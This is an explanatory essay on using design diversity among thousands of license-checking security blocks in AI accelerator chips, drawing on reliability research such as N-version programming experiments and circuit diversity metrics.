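# Design diversity among the security blocks of an AI chip

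## Security blocks on an AI chip and the flaw they could share

Design diversity means building several components that do the same job in different ways, so that a mistake in one does not make the others fail. Here, the components are security blocks, small circuits in an AI chip that check whether the chip's owner still has permission to use it and stop part of the chip when the permission runs out. A chip might hold thousands of them. If they are all exact copies, a flaw found in one will be in all the others.

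AI chips, or accelerators, are the processors companies use to train and run AI models. People who want to regulate AI are interested in them because hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical installations that draw a great deal of power, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and the number of operations a chip performs roughly indicates what its owner can build with it. Export controls already rely on this reasoning, but they apply at the point of sale, and Ansari points out that they include no way to verify where a chip goes afterwards or what its owner does with it.

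A license check inside the chip would extend control past the sale. The fastest way to add one is in firmware, the low-level code that runs directly on the chip. James Petrie worked out a scheme of this sort before he proposed the security blocks, but its security depends on a few checks in known places. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the standard attack in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Someone with physical access disturbs the chip's supply voltage just as it checks the signature on its firmware, and an unprotected chip then accepts code that the manufacturer never signed. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore proposed thousands of checks built into the silicon.

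### The license cycle

Each security block is a dead man's switch. It stops by default and runs only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. It works this way because an "off" signal might not reach a stolen chip whose location is unknown and whose new owner keeps it shielded and offline.

1. The block draws a nonce, a number it will use only once. A true random number generator (TRNG) inside the block produces it from physical noise, as a string of 128 random bits.
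2. The chip sends the nonce out, probably through its owner, to the authorizer, the party that issues licenses. That could be a national regulator or a group of countries under an agreement.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the nonce with a private key that it keeps to itself. The signed message is the license.
4. The license travels back to the block, which checks the signature and checks that the license answers the nonce it sent.
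5. If the license is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, a stored count of the operations it will still permit.

From then on, the allowance drops by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block halts its essential logic, which is the part of the chip's normal work that the block performs or controls. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that a thief has unplugged will not work when it is plugged back in.

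The essential logic can be almost anything the chip cannot do without. Petrie suggests addition, or the switches that pass messages between parts of the chip. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. This freedom lets designers put blocks where signal timing is least tight. Petrie also wants the transistors that do the useful work right next to the ones that do the checking, so that anyone who tampers with the check risks breaking the part they hoped to use.

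The nonce is there to prevent reuse. Without it, an owner could save one license and feed it to the block forever. Petrie puts the chance that a fresh nonce matches one the authorizer has already licensed at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licenses per block per day, and five years of use. (Those inputs actually multiply to about 3.65 trillion licenses, a tenth of the figure in Petrie's footnote, which would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance is negligible either way.)

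In public-key cryptography, a private key makes signatures and a matching public key can only check them, so the block can verify signatures without holding a secret. An attacker who scans the chip or measures a side channel such as its power use could recover only the public key, which cannot sign anything. Petrie would fix the public key in the circuit at manufacture, using mask ROM, so that nobody can set it wrongly later, by accident or on purpose. Petrie picks the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) for the signatures because it is widely used and has had years of scrutiny.

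Everything outside the block counts as untrusted. Another circuit, perhaps one of the small control processors that Nvidia already puts on its chips, has to collect thousands of nonces and return thousands of licenses. That circuit can lose a license or deliver it late, but it cannot forge one.

### Size, and whom the blocks must stop

Signature checking takes up nearly all of a block. Petrie relies on a compact elliptic-curve processor that Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter described in the research literature on smart cards. It has fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds to 40,000. The random number generator adds very few, since one published design needs about 70. Ten thousand blocks would have 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, the accelerator Petrie uses for comparison.

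These numbers come from circuits that other people built for other purposes, and nobody has measured a finished security block. The 0.5% is a ratio of transistor counts, which Petrie treats as a share of the chip's area, and it leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licenses. Petrie also assumes 10,000 blocks when estimating area but 1,000 when counting licenses, and the 10 kilobytes of nonce data that Petrie expects a chip to send fits the smaller number better. Even if the blocks took up several times the estimated area, they would still be a small part of an H100.

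Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use in bulk, meaning 10,000 chips or more, so an attacker who unlocks a handful in a laboratory has not defeated the scheme. The main opponent is a covert, non-governmental project with about $1 billion and serious hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips at scale. Petrie's "ambitious" opponent is a nation state that possesses the chips and acts openly. It may have helped design or manufacture the chip, have the tools and skilled staff for sophisticated physical attacks, and know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

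The blocks also must not give anyone a way to shut down legitimate chips, smuggle data out of them or alter their computations.

### From code to silicon: RTL design, netlist and layout

Whether two blocks are "the same" depends on the design stage at which they are compared. Chip designers write code, and software turns it into a physical circuit in steps.

Suppose the left-or-right switch's block keeps the allowance in a two-bit counter. The designer writes code that checks whether the counter is above zero. If it is, the circuit sends the packet left or right according to the address bit, and otherwise it sends nothing. Such code is called the register-transfer level (RTL) design. It specifies what the circuit does but not which gates do it.

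Synthesis software then picks the gates, and four are enough for this switch. An OR gate outputs 1 if either bit of the counter is 1. An inverter flips the address bit. Two AND gates, one for each direction, let a packet through only if the OR gate outputs 1 and the address bit selects their direction. The netlist is the list of these gates and the connections between them. Other netlists would behave identically, since the same logic can be built from gates in more than one way.

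Finally, placement and routing software produces the layout by giving each gate a position on the silicon and drawing the wires. The inverter might sit beside the OR gate or three rows above it. The switch would work the same in both cases, but someone targeting it with a laser or an ion beam would have to aim at a different spot.

Suppose the designer mistakenly writes code that subtracts one from the counter for every packet that arrives, including packets the switch refuses. When a packet arrives while the allowance is 0, the switch refuses it, but the two-bit counter rolls over from 0 to 3. This reopens the switch without a new license. Every netlist the software derives from this code contains the mistake, and so does every layout of those netlists.

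### One flaw, every copy

Thousands of copies of a security block are a strong defense against an attack that works on one block at a time. With 10,000 blocks on each of its 10,000 chips, the billion-dollar project would have to defeat 100 million blocks and could spend only $10 on each. Editing the finished circuit with a focused ion beam looks hopeless at that price, and Petrie adds that the most common of these tools cannot resolve features as small as those on current AI chips. Fault injection, which disturbs a circuit so that it computes wrongly, is unreliable even against a single check.

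Petrie presents this as a reversal of the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker has to succeed only once. With chip locking, the attacker has to defeat multiple blocks. It is not quite clear how many, because Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get past every block and in another that a majority would be enough. The number depends on how much of the chip's work can bypass a block that has stopped.

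If all the blocks share a flaw, an attacker is about as likely to defeat all of them as to defeat one. Engineers call the failure of many copies from one cause a common-mode failure, and adding more copies does not prevent it. If the nation state in Petrie's threat model can forge ECDSA signatures, it can use the same method to answer the nonces of all 100 million blocks, and the last takes hardly more effort than the first. A coding mistake like the one in the switch would also open every block. An outside disturbance that pushes every random number generator toward predictable output might do the same, as might a backdoor added to the design before manufacture. Fault injection can also be a common-mode failure, so Petrie recommends that blocks make their critical checks at randomly different moments to keep an attacker from synchronizing one disturbance with all of them.

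Petrie addresses the risk of a shared flaw in a few sentences at the start of the paper's fifth section. A chip can carry several different block designs, so that "no single vulnerability would compromise the whole chip." Petrie writes that it "may be worthwhile" to produce several physical layouts from the main RTL design. Some blocks could keep the same architecture but replace ECDSA with other public-key algorithms, ideally including several that would withstand a quantum computer. Petrie then sketches blocks that use no random numbers, no public-key cryptography, or no cryptography at all.

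These suggestions would not all protect against the same problems. A new layout would not have fixed the rolled-over counter or slowed down a forger. A different signature algorithm would stop the forger, but it could still be used with the same faulty counter. Petrie does not specify which variation would counter which attack, how many variants to use, or how to divide the blocks among them, and does not estimate the cost of designing and checking them all. The 0.5% figure covers 10,000 copies of the main design.

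### One guarded processor instead

The main alternative to scattered blocks is a single, well-protected checking device. Petrie helped develop that idea too. Petrie and Aarne described flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, for ARIA, a British research funding agency. FlexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against agreed rules, such as a limit on total computation. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering.

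How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the developer is promising. If the developer only needs to prove what its chips did in the past, the enclosure can be tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors would notice if someone had opened many of the enclosures. A promise about future use requires an enclosure that responds to tampering by permanently disabling the accelerator before the intruder reaches the logic or the keys, because an owner who no longer cares about discovery could otherwise break in.

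According to Ansari, thousands of security blocks provide redundancy, but they lie exposed across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. One enclosed processor is easier to harden physically, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has yet worked out how much routing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor would slow the chip down. For the near term, Ansari favors adapting chips' existing performance counters where the regulated companies cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for the more demanding job of international verification. This plan does not include the scattered blocks.

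The objection about exposure is fair but not decisive, since a chip can have both security blocks and a secure enclosure, which Petrie lists among the countermeasures for such a chip. An enclosure doesn't protect against a shared flaw, because a forged license comes in through the same channel as a genuine one and breaks no seal. A chip with one guarantee processor then has no other defense, whereas a chip with several kinds of block might have one.

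FlexHEG would be easier to repair. Petrie and Aarne want its rules, and the logic that checks them, to accept updates if enough of the designated parties approve. The security blocks are fixed circuits, so a flaw found after manufacture stays for the life of the chip, and any protection that variety can offer has to be built in from the start. That makes it more important to check the design beforehand, which is harder with the scattered approach. Petrie and Aarne observe that hardware deeply integrated into an accelerator is harder for an attacker to disable but also harder for an outsider to audit. Each further variant would give the auditors another circuit to examine.

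Ansari rates hardware off-switches like Petrie's as "requires R&D", the third of four steps from deployable to speculative. This rating is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms in general, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

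No company has publicly described a chip with such blocks, and as of December 2026 no US law requires them. The nearest bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it would not switch off a diverted chip. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defense bill, which Congress has yet to pass. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a license before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

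## Why many identical copies can fail together

Unlocking n security blocks that share a design costs an attacker F + c × n, where F is the one-time cost of finding a method that works on the design and c is the cost of using it on each block.

In Petrie's threat model, a project has $1 billion to spend on 100 million blocks, or $10 per block. If editing one block's circuit costs $10 in labor and machine time, the edits use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for developing the technique. Doubling the number of blocks on each chip would double the cost of the edits.

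Now suppose the project instead spends $500 million on finding a way to forge licenses. At two licenses per block per day, running every block for five years takes 365 billion forgeries. If each costs a millionth of a dollar in computing time, they come to $365,000 in total, or about a third of a cent per block. Twice as many blocks would add another $365,000, which a project of this size would hardly notice. (These prices are assumptions, but forgery would remain the cheaper attack even if its price per license were 100 times higher.)

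Some attacks work on a whole chip at once. If disturbing the supply voltage once could open every block on a chip, the project could spend $100,000 on each of its 10,000 chips, no matter how many blocks each chip had.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, draw the same distinction for a group of servers, any one of which can keep a service running. If each server has its own well-chosen password, an attacker must do N times the guessing to get into all N, but if they all run software with the same back door, an attacker who gets into one can get into the rest with hardly any more effort.

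Redundancy therefore protects against circuit edits but not against forged licenses. To limit how many blocks a single flaw exposes to forgery, the designer needs diversity. If a chip has five designs in equal numbers and the forgery works on one, the attackers have spent $500 million to unlock a fifth of the blocks and must start looking for a flaw in the next design.

Petrie applies similar reasoning to keys, and would give each block that has to store a secret a different one, so that an attacker who reads out one secret can't use it to unlock the others. The authorizer could also use different keys for different batches of chips, which limits what a thief gains by stealing one key. Both measures make the attacker repeat work that would otherwise be needed only once. Neither helps if the flaw is in the circuit that checks the licenses.

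### The chance that two designs fail together

A second design helps more when the same attacker is less likely to break both. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of being broken. If their failures are statistically independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the other's chance of failing, the chance that both are broken is 0.01%.

Software engineers once relied on similar arithmetic for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why writing the versions separately does not make their failures independent.

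They imagine everyone who might write the program and ask what share of them would get a particular input x wrong. They call this share θ(x). It is high for inputs that are hard to handle and low for easy ones. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x) squared. But inputs arrive at random, so θ is itself a random quantity, written Θ. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both programs fail is

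P(both fail) = (E[Θ])² + Var(Θ)

E[Θ] is the average of Θ, so its square is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(Θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise, so when difficulty varies, two separately written programs will, on average, fail together more often than independence implies.

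Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another, and someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Although neither coin affects the other, the chance that both land tails is 0.26 rather than 0.25, because they share the same condition.

The difference grows quickly when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. Majority voting among five versions would reduce that rate by more than five orders of magnitude if failures were independent, but the reduction is about two orders in the model. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions in the model, compared with five if failures are independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of Θ, so they chose a distribution that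 seemed reasonable. Their formula also averages over all the pairs of programs that people might write, and a particular pair may never fail on the same input.

For security blocks, the challenge that varies is the attacker. One attacker may have a laboratory and good engineers, while another also has unpublished mathematical results, and the designer does not know which kind to expect. Θ is then the chance that a given attacker breaks a design, and its variance is large if a few attackers are much more capable than the rest.

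Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same pool of programmers working in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from a different method of development. The hope is that what is hard for one method will be easy for another, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains. Each version then has its own Θ, and the formula becomes

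P(both fail) = E[Θ_A] × E[Θ_B] + Cov(Θ_A, Θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if attackers who do well against design A also tend to do well against design B, and zero if success against one is unrelated to success against the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when attackers who are good at breaking A tend to be worse than average at breaking B. Two such designs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and Miller proved only that this is possible. Whether a real pair of designs does so depends on how they differ.

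### Three designs and an unusually capable attacker

Suppose a chip has three designs of security block. There is a 90% chance that the attacker is an ordinary one, who can break each design with a chance of 0.02. There is a 10% chance that the attacker has a capability the designers did not expect, perhaps a secret method against elliptic-curve cryptography, and can break each design with a chance of 0.6. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

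The average chance of breaking a design is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078. If the failures were independent, the chance of breaking all three designs would be 0.078³, or about 0.0005. The actual chance is 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.6³, or about 0.022. This is roughly 45 times higher, and almost all of the 0.022 comes from the unusual attacker.

The calculation goes wrong because the fall of one design is evidence about the attacker. Once one design has fallen, the chance that the attacker has the unusual capability rises from 10% to 77%, and the chance that a second design will fall rises from 7.8% to 47%. It would take 11 such designs, instead of three, to bring the risk of losing all of them below 0.05%. Three designs are still better than three copies of one design, which have a 7.8% chance of all falling together.

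If the unusual capability works on only one of the designs, perhaps because the other two use unrelated mathematics, the chance that all three fall drops to 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.02², or about 0.00003. Some of this improvement comes just from the other two designs being stronger, since their average chance of falling is 0.02 instead of 0.078.

A fairer comparison assumes three unusual capabilities, each of which works on a different design. An attacker has a 10% chance of having each one and never has more than one. Each design still has an average probability of 0.078 of being broken, as in the original example, but the probability that all three are broken is only about 0.00008, a sixth of the figure for independent failures. The covariance between any two of these designs is negative because an attacker who is good at breaking one has only the ordinary chance against the others.

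| Unusual capability | All three designs fall | At least two fall |
|---|---|---|
| One capability that works on all three | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| One capability that works on one design | 0.003% | 0.35% |
| Three capabilities, one for each design | 0.008% | 0.80% |
| For comparison: independent failures at 7.8% each | 0.047% | 1.7% |

The last column covers the case where an attacker needs to defeat most of the blocks rather than all of them. If each design guards a third of the blocks and defeating two thirds is enough to make the chip useful, a capability that works on all three designs has a 6.6% chance of succeeding, only slightly below the 7.8% for a single-design chip.

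Adding more designs would not help here. If the attacker needs to break a majority, the risk rises again after three designs, passes 7.8% at 15, and approaches 10%. An attacker with a 0.6 chance of breaking each design becomes increasingly certain to break more than half of them as their number grows. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in voting software, where additional versions tend to outvote the correct ones on inputs that most programmers would get wrong.

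Using their model, Littlewood and Miller found the best way to allocate different methods among the versions in certain systems that keep working as long as one version works. For systems that need two out of three versions to work, they found no simple rule that didn't depend on conditions nobody can check in practice. A chip that is useless unless the attacker has broken every design is therefore both safer and easier to reason about. Whether a chip has this property depends partly on where the variants sit and what each controls.

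### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, write programs from the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Most of the work was geometry, such as checking whether a set of points fits inside a circle.

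Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared the 241 values each program produced with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. Any difference counted as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

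The researchers had suspected that people make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work alone, and the faults they found fit that. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding made the programs give wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. These shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so they were not a product of one university's teaching.

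The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent it, and three of his former students. About five years after first presenting the work, Knight and Leveson quoted their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis said they had used a "casual programming process" and had not tested N-version programming as his group at UCLA practiced it. The critics also considered the programs too small and the testing inadequate. A UCLA study with six versions had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults programmers removed before acceptance.

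Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. A count of identical faults can't show whether the programs were independent, because programs can fail together without having the same fault. Some of Knight and Leveson's own programs failed on the same inputs because of mistakes in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

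The strongest point made in reply to the critics was that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Those programs were developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was part of the group that reached this conclusion. The critics may be right that a stricter process leaves fewer faults, but there was no evidence that it makes the remaining faults independent.

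Knight and Leveson claimed less than some of their critics thought. They said their result applied to one problem and might not extend to others, and that N-version programming could still be useful if nobody relied on independence to estimate its reliability. Their position is close to what became the general view. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement about how much more.

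Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI systems instead of students. They varied the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the same kind of million-input run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The shared failures came from a few recurring bugs, which the researchers trace mostly to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

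Diversity still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three with majority voting failed 131 times. About two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. AI tools may make it easy to write many versions of a security block's RTL design, but the versions could still share mistakes that the specification makes likely.

These experiments tested programs rather than chips. Simulated faults in diverse circuits are more direct evidence about hardware, but the program experiments are still relevant because designers could make the same kinds of mistakes in either, such as misunderstanding what a counter should do when it reaches zero.

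### From accidental faults to deliberate attack

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability can be used to analyse attacks. Many people who work in security disagree because an attack, unlike a programmer's mistake, is aimed at a chosen target. Littlewood and Strigini compare this to an older objection about software. Some engineers argued that software failures were not random, because a program with a bug fails every time it gets the same input. But nobody knows when such an input will arrive, so the failure is uncertain for the person relying on the program.

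An attack is uncertain in a similar way, because the attacker does not fully know the system and the owner does not know the attacker. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the probabilities will often be degrees of belief, because there is no record of past events to count. They write that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. The 10% chance of an unusual attacker in the three-design example would therefore have to be a judgment, and experts could reasonably disagree about it. The models are still useful for comparing designs, since one arrangement may be better than another over a wide range of such judgments.

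Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Independence is even harder to test in security blocks, because a chip maker cannot hire a million attackers to match the million inputs that Knight and Leveson could run.

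An attacker who has broken one design may have learned something that helps with the next. If so, the risk is higher than the formula gives, because the models assume that the designs fail independently once the challenge is fixed. A limited budget has the opposite effect. Littlewood and Strigini note that an enemy with few resources is unlikely to attack two distant sites at once, which lowers the correlation between their failures. A project that has to divide $1 billion among three designs is in a similar position.

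Littlewood and Strigini recommend sorting attacks into types and estimating how well each defense does against each type. Their example is a pair of programs that watch a network for intruders. If at least one of the programs has about the same chance of missing every attack within a type, the covariance within that type is about zero. When this holds for every type, the designer can multiply the two programs' chances of failing within each type, weight each product by how common the type is, and add the results. The three-design calculation works this way, with two types of attacker. An overall success rate for each design would not be enough, since using the average of 0.078 produced the misleading figure of 0.0005.

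They also distinguish three ways of making designs differ, which they call separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity:

- Separation means keeping the designs apart, for instance by giving them to teams that do not communicate. The best one can hope for is independence, and Knight and Leveson's students fell well short of it.
- With forced diversity, someone requires the teams to work differently, for example by using different algorithms.
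- Tailored diversity goes further and picks each design to be strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

Petrie's proposal to use blocks with different security assumptions is closest to tailored diversity. It requires the designer to name the capability that each variant should withstand, and it offers less protection against a capability that nobody has thought of.

Choosing the two strongest designs does not always give the strongest pair. In the example, two designs that share a weakness each have a 7.8% chance of falling, and the chance that both fall is 3.6%. If one of them is replaced by a weaker design that has a 20% chance of falling to any attacker, with or without the unusual capability, the chance that both fall is only 1.6%.

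However, Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues (2020) warn in their survey, *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, that diversity does little for badly insecure components. If half of all attackers could break the replacement, the chance of both designs being broken would be 3.9%, and the chip would have been safer with the shared weakness.

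## Making several layouts from one RTL design

A chip maker can make more than one kind of security block from a single RTL design. The software that turns RTL code into a layout makes thousands of small choices, and changing its settings changes those choices. Petrie suggests producing several layouts of the main block this way. Nobody is known to have done this for a security block, so the evidence on what it achieves comes from research on fault-tolerant circuits, most of it in simulation.

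### From code to finished layout

The left-or-right switch with the two-bit allowance counter is small enough to follow through every step. Synthesis software picks the gates from a cell library, a catalog of ready-made gates for a particular manufacturing process. The version described earlier uses an OR gate, an inverter and two AND gates, but three NOR gates and an inverter can do the same job. A NOR gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 0, so the one that takes the two counter bits outputs 1 when the allowance has run out. The second NOR gate combines this signal with the address bit, the third combines it with the inverted address bit, and their outputs send the packet left or right.

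A designer can get different layouts from the same RTL by barring certain gates, switching cell libraries or changing the optimization target, since design software picks different gates when optimizing for speed than for area or power. In *An approach to quantifying hardware diversity against common cause failures*, a master's thesis on paired processors in cars, Alcaide i Portet (2018) suggests that using two different libraries may keep manufacturing variations from making both circuits fail. Different transistor shapes may likewise keep drops in the supply voltage from making both fail.

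The designer can vary placement by changing the outline of the block, perhaps from a square to a long strip, or by starting the software from a different random arrangement. Routing can vary in the paths of the wires and the metal layers they run on. If a signal would arrive too late, the placement and routing software may enlarge a gate or add a buffer, a gate that only strengthens a signal, so two layouts made from one netlist often differ by a few gates.

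Finally, three programs check the finished layout. One confirms that every signal arrives in time. Another checks that the shapes on the silicon obey the factory's rules on width and spacing. The third extracts the circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist.

The layouts all have the same behavior and algorithm, and they share any logical error in the RTL, such as a counter that rolls over from 0 to 3.

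Some variety may arise without extra work. If the software places a block's gates together with the logic around them, each block gets its own layout. Petrie wants checking and working transistors side by side, which would favor this kind of placement. But an accelerator contains many copies of the same processing core, and designers commonly lay out such a core once and repeat it. Blocks at the same spot in each core would then be identical unless someone deliberately varied them.

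### Four degrees of difference

| Variant | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Moved or mirrored copy | Position or orientation on the chip | Arrangement of the gates within the block |
| New placement of the same netlist | Arrangement of the gates and wires | Gates and their connections, apart from small timing repairs |
| New netlist | Gates, connections and arrangement | Usually the registers; the algorithm and any error in the RTL design |
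| Independently written RTL | The code, and with it most of the circuit | The specification and any mistake it invites |

An attacker who has found the sensitive gate in one block can calculate where it is in a moved or mirrored copy. In a copy with a new placement, the attacker has to search for the gate again, but it still does the same thing once found. The next section covers experiments on real hardware that address how much this search slows an attacker down.

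Petrie's several layouts could be any of the first three kinds, but only independently written RTL might remove the faulty counter. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2017), a catalog of methods for keeping supercomputers running, recommends using versions written by different people or teams, or produced with different tools. These can protect against misread specifications, mistakes in implementing them and bugs in the tools. A designer could get some protection against tool bugs by running the same code through two vendors' synthesis software. Protecting against the other mistakes requires a second author, and Knight and Leveson's students showed how often separate authors make mistakes in the same places.

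High-level synthesis generates the RTL design from a description in a language such as C, so one description can lead to circuits with different internal structures. *Common-Mode Failure Mitigation* describes an automatic search for the most diverse of these circuits, and reports considerably more diversity than a search that starts from RTL. An error in the original description would still affect all the circuits generated from it.

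### Proving that two netlists behave alike

Anyone who changes a block's gates has to show that the block still works. Testing a sample of inputs could miss a rare error, so chip designers use equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input.

The checker connects both circuits to the same inputs and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if its two inputs differ. It looks for an input that makes any of these XOR gates output 1. The switch's two counter bits and one address bit have eight combinations, and the OR and NOR versions agree on all of them. A 128-bit nonce alone has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try, so for larger circuits the checker converts the problem into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. If the solver finishes in a reasonable time, it either finds an input on which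 the circuits differ or proves that none exists.

Security blocks also have memory, so their outputs depend on what has happened since they were switched on. If both circuits have the same registers, the checker can match each register in one circuit to its counterpart in the other. It then treats each register's current value as an extra input and its next value as an extra output. If the circuits start in the same state and always compute the same next state, they can never diverge.

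This method suits new netlists because synthesis usually keeps the registers. Independently written RTL may have no matching registers. For example, one author might count an allowance down to zero, while another counts usage up to a limit. The checker must then analyze whole sequences of operations, which is much harder. Circuits that multiply large numbers are also known to be difficult for such tools, and checking an ECDSA signature involves a lot of multiplication.

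The equivalence proof shows only that a netlist matches the RTL, so every netlist that reproduces the RTL's counter rollover bug would pass. The proof also assumes that all the gates work. Circuits that give the same outputs for every input can still behave differently when something disturbs them, which is why the new netlist is useful.

### Measuring diversity

Suppose a stuck-at-1 fault, which holds a wire permanently at 1, affects the wire that signals whether any allowance is left. In the OR version, a 1 on that wire means that some allowance is left, so the switch stays open permanently. In the NOR version, a 1 means that the allowance has run out, so the same fault keeps the switch shut.

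If the fault holds the counter's lower bit at 1, both switches stay open because both netlists read the same counter. This would be true even if the two layouts were completely different.

Mitra, Saxena and McCluskey (2002), in *A design diversity metric and analysis of redundant systems*, proposed a way to put a number on this. Let fᵢ be a fault in one circuit and fⱼ a fault in the other. The diversity of the pair is

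D = Σ P(fᵢ, fⱼ) × dᵢⱼ

where P(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the chance that this pair of faults occurs and dᵢⱼ is the chance that the two circuits do not then give the same wrong output. If D is 1, the circuits never fail identically. Mitra and colleagues found that different implementations are not always more reliable than identical ones when several modules fail independently, so a designer has to analyze the particular pair.

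With the stuck counter bit, the switches score surprisingly well on this metric. They are wrong only when the allowance is zero, in two of the eight input combinations. If all eight are equally likely, dᵢⱼ is 0.75, even though both switches are now permanently open. But only the zero-allowance inputs matter for a lock, and on those dᵢⱼ is 0. Anyone who uses D on security blocks should calculate it for those inputs alone.

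Researchers also have to decide which faults to count. Alcaide i Portet points out that nobody can realistically work out the probability of every pair of faults, so in practice researchers treat all pairs as equally likely and inject faults at random. In the thesis, Alcaide i Portet tried this on 11 small benchmark circuits, each synthesized for three different speeds. Every pair of versions scored above 0.996, although the parts where speed was not critical were quite similar. Two random faults rarely hit matching places, so they rarely imitate a common-mode failure, and even nearly identical circuits would get close to the top score.

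Alcaide i Portet's alternative, called DIMP, compares the gates a signal passes through on its way from each input to each output. If the signal passes through NAND, NOR, NOT and XOR gates in one circuit and NAND, NOR and XOR gates in the other, six of the seven gates match, and the diversity of this pair of paths is one seventh. Longer paths count for more because timing faults are more likely to affect them. On the same 11 circuits, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 1. Versions with targets of 0.3 and 0.6 nanoseconds were usually the most alike. Most of the circuits would have taken about 0.7 nanoseconds without optimization, so the software had to speed them up in similar ways for both targets.

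The thesis then simulated falling supply voltage in several 8-bit adders that normally run at 1 volt. Two pairs that scored 0.96 and 1 began to give different wrong answers at 0.8 volts. A pair that scored 0.41 gave either correct answers or identical wrong ones until the voltage fell to 0.7 volts. The scores were therefore of some use in judging how pairs respond to voltage drops, at least for these adders.

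DIMP scores may be a poor guide to other faults. The pair that scored 1 was an adder made of NAND gates and a copy with each NAND replaced by an AND gate followed by an inverter. The two adders have no gate types in common, but they are wired to the same plan. If a NAND gate's output in the first adder and the matching inverter's output in the second are both stuck at 1, the adders make exactly the same mistakes. When Alcaide i Portet adapted DIMP to manufacturing variations, its scores did not correlate strongly with the simulated failures.

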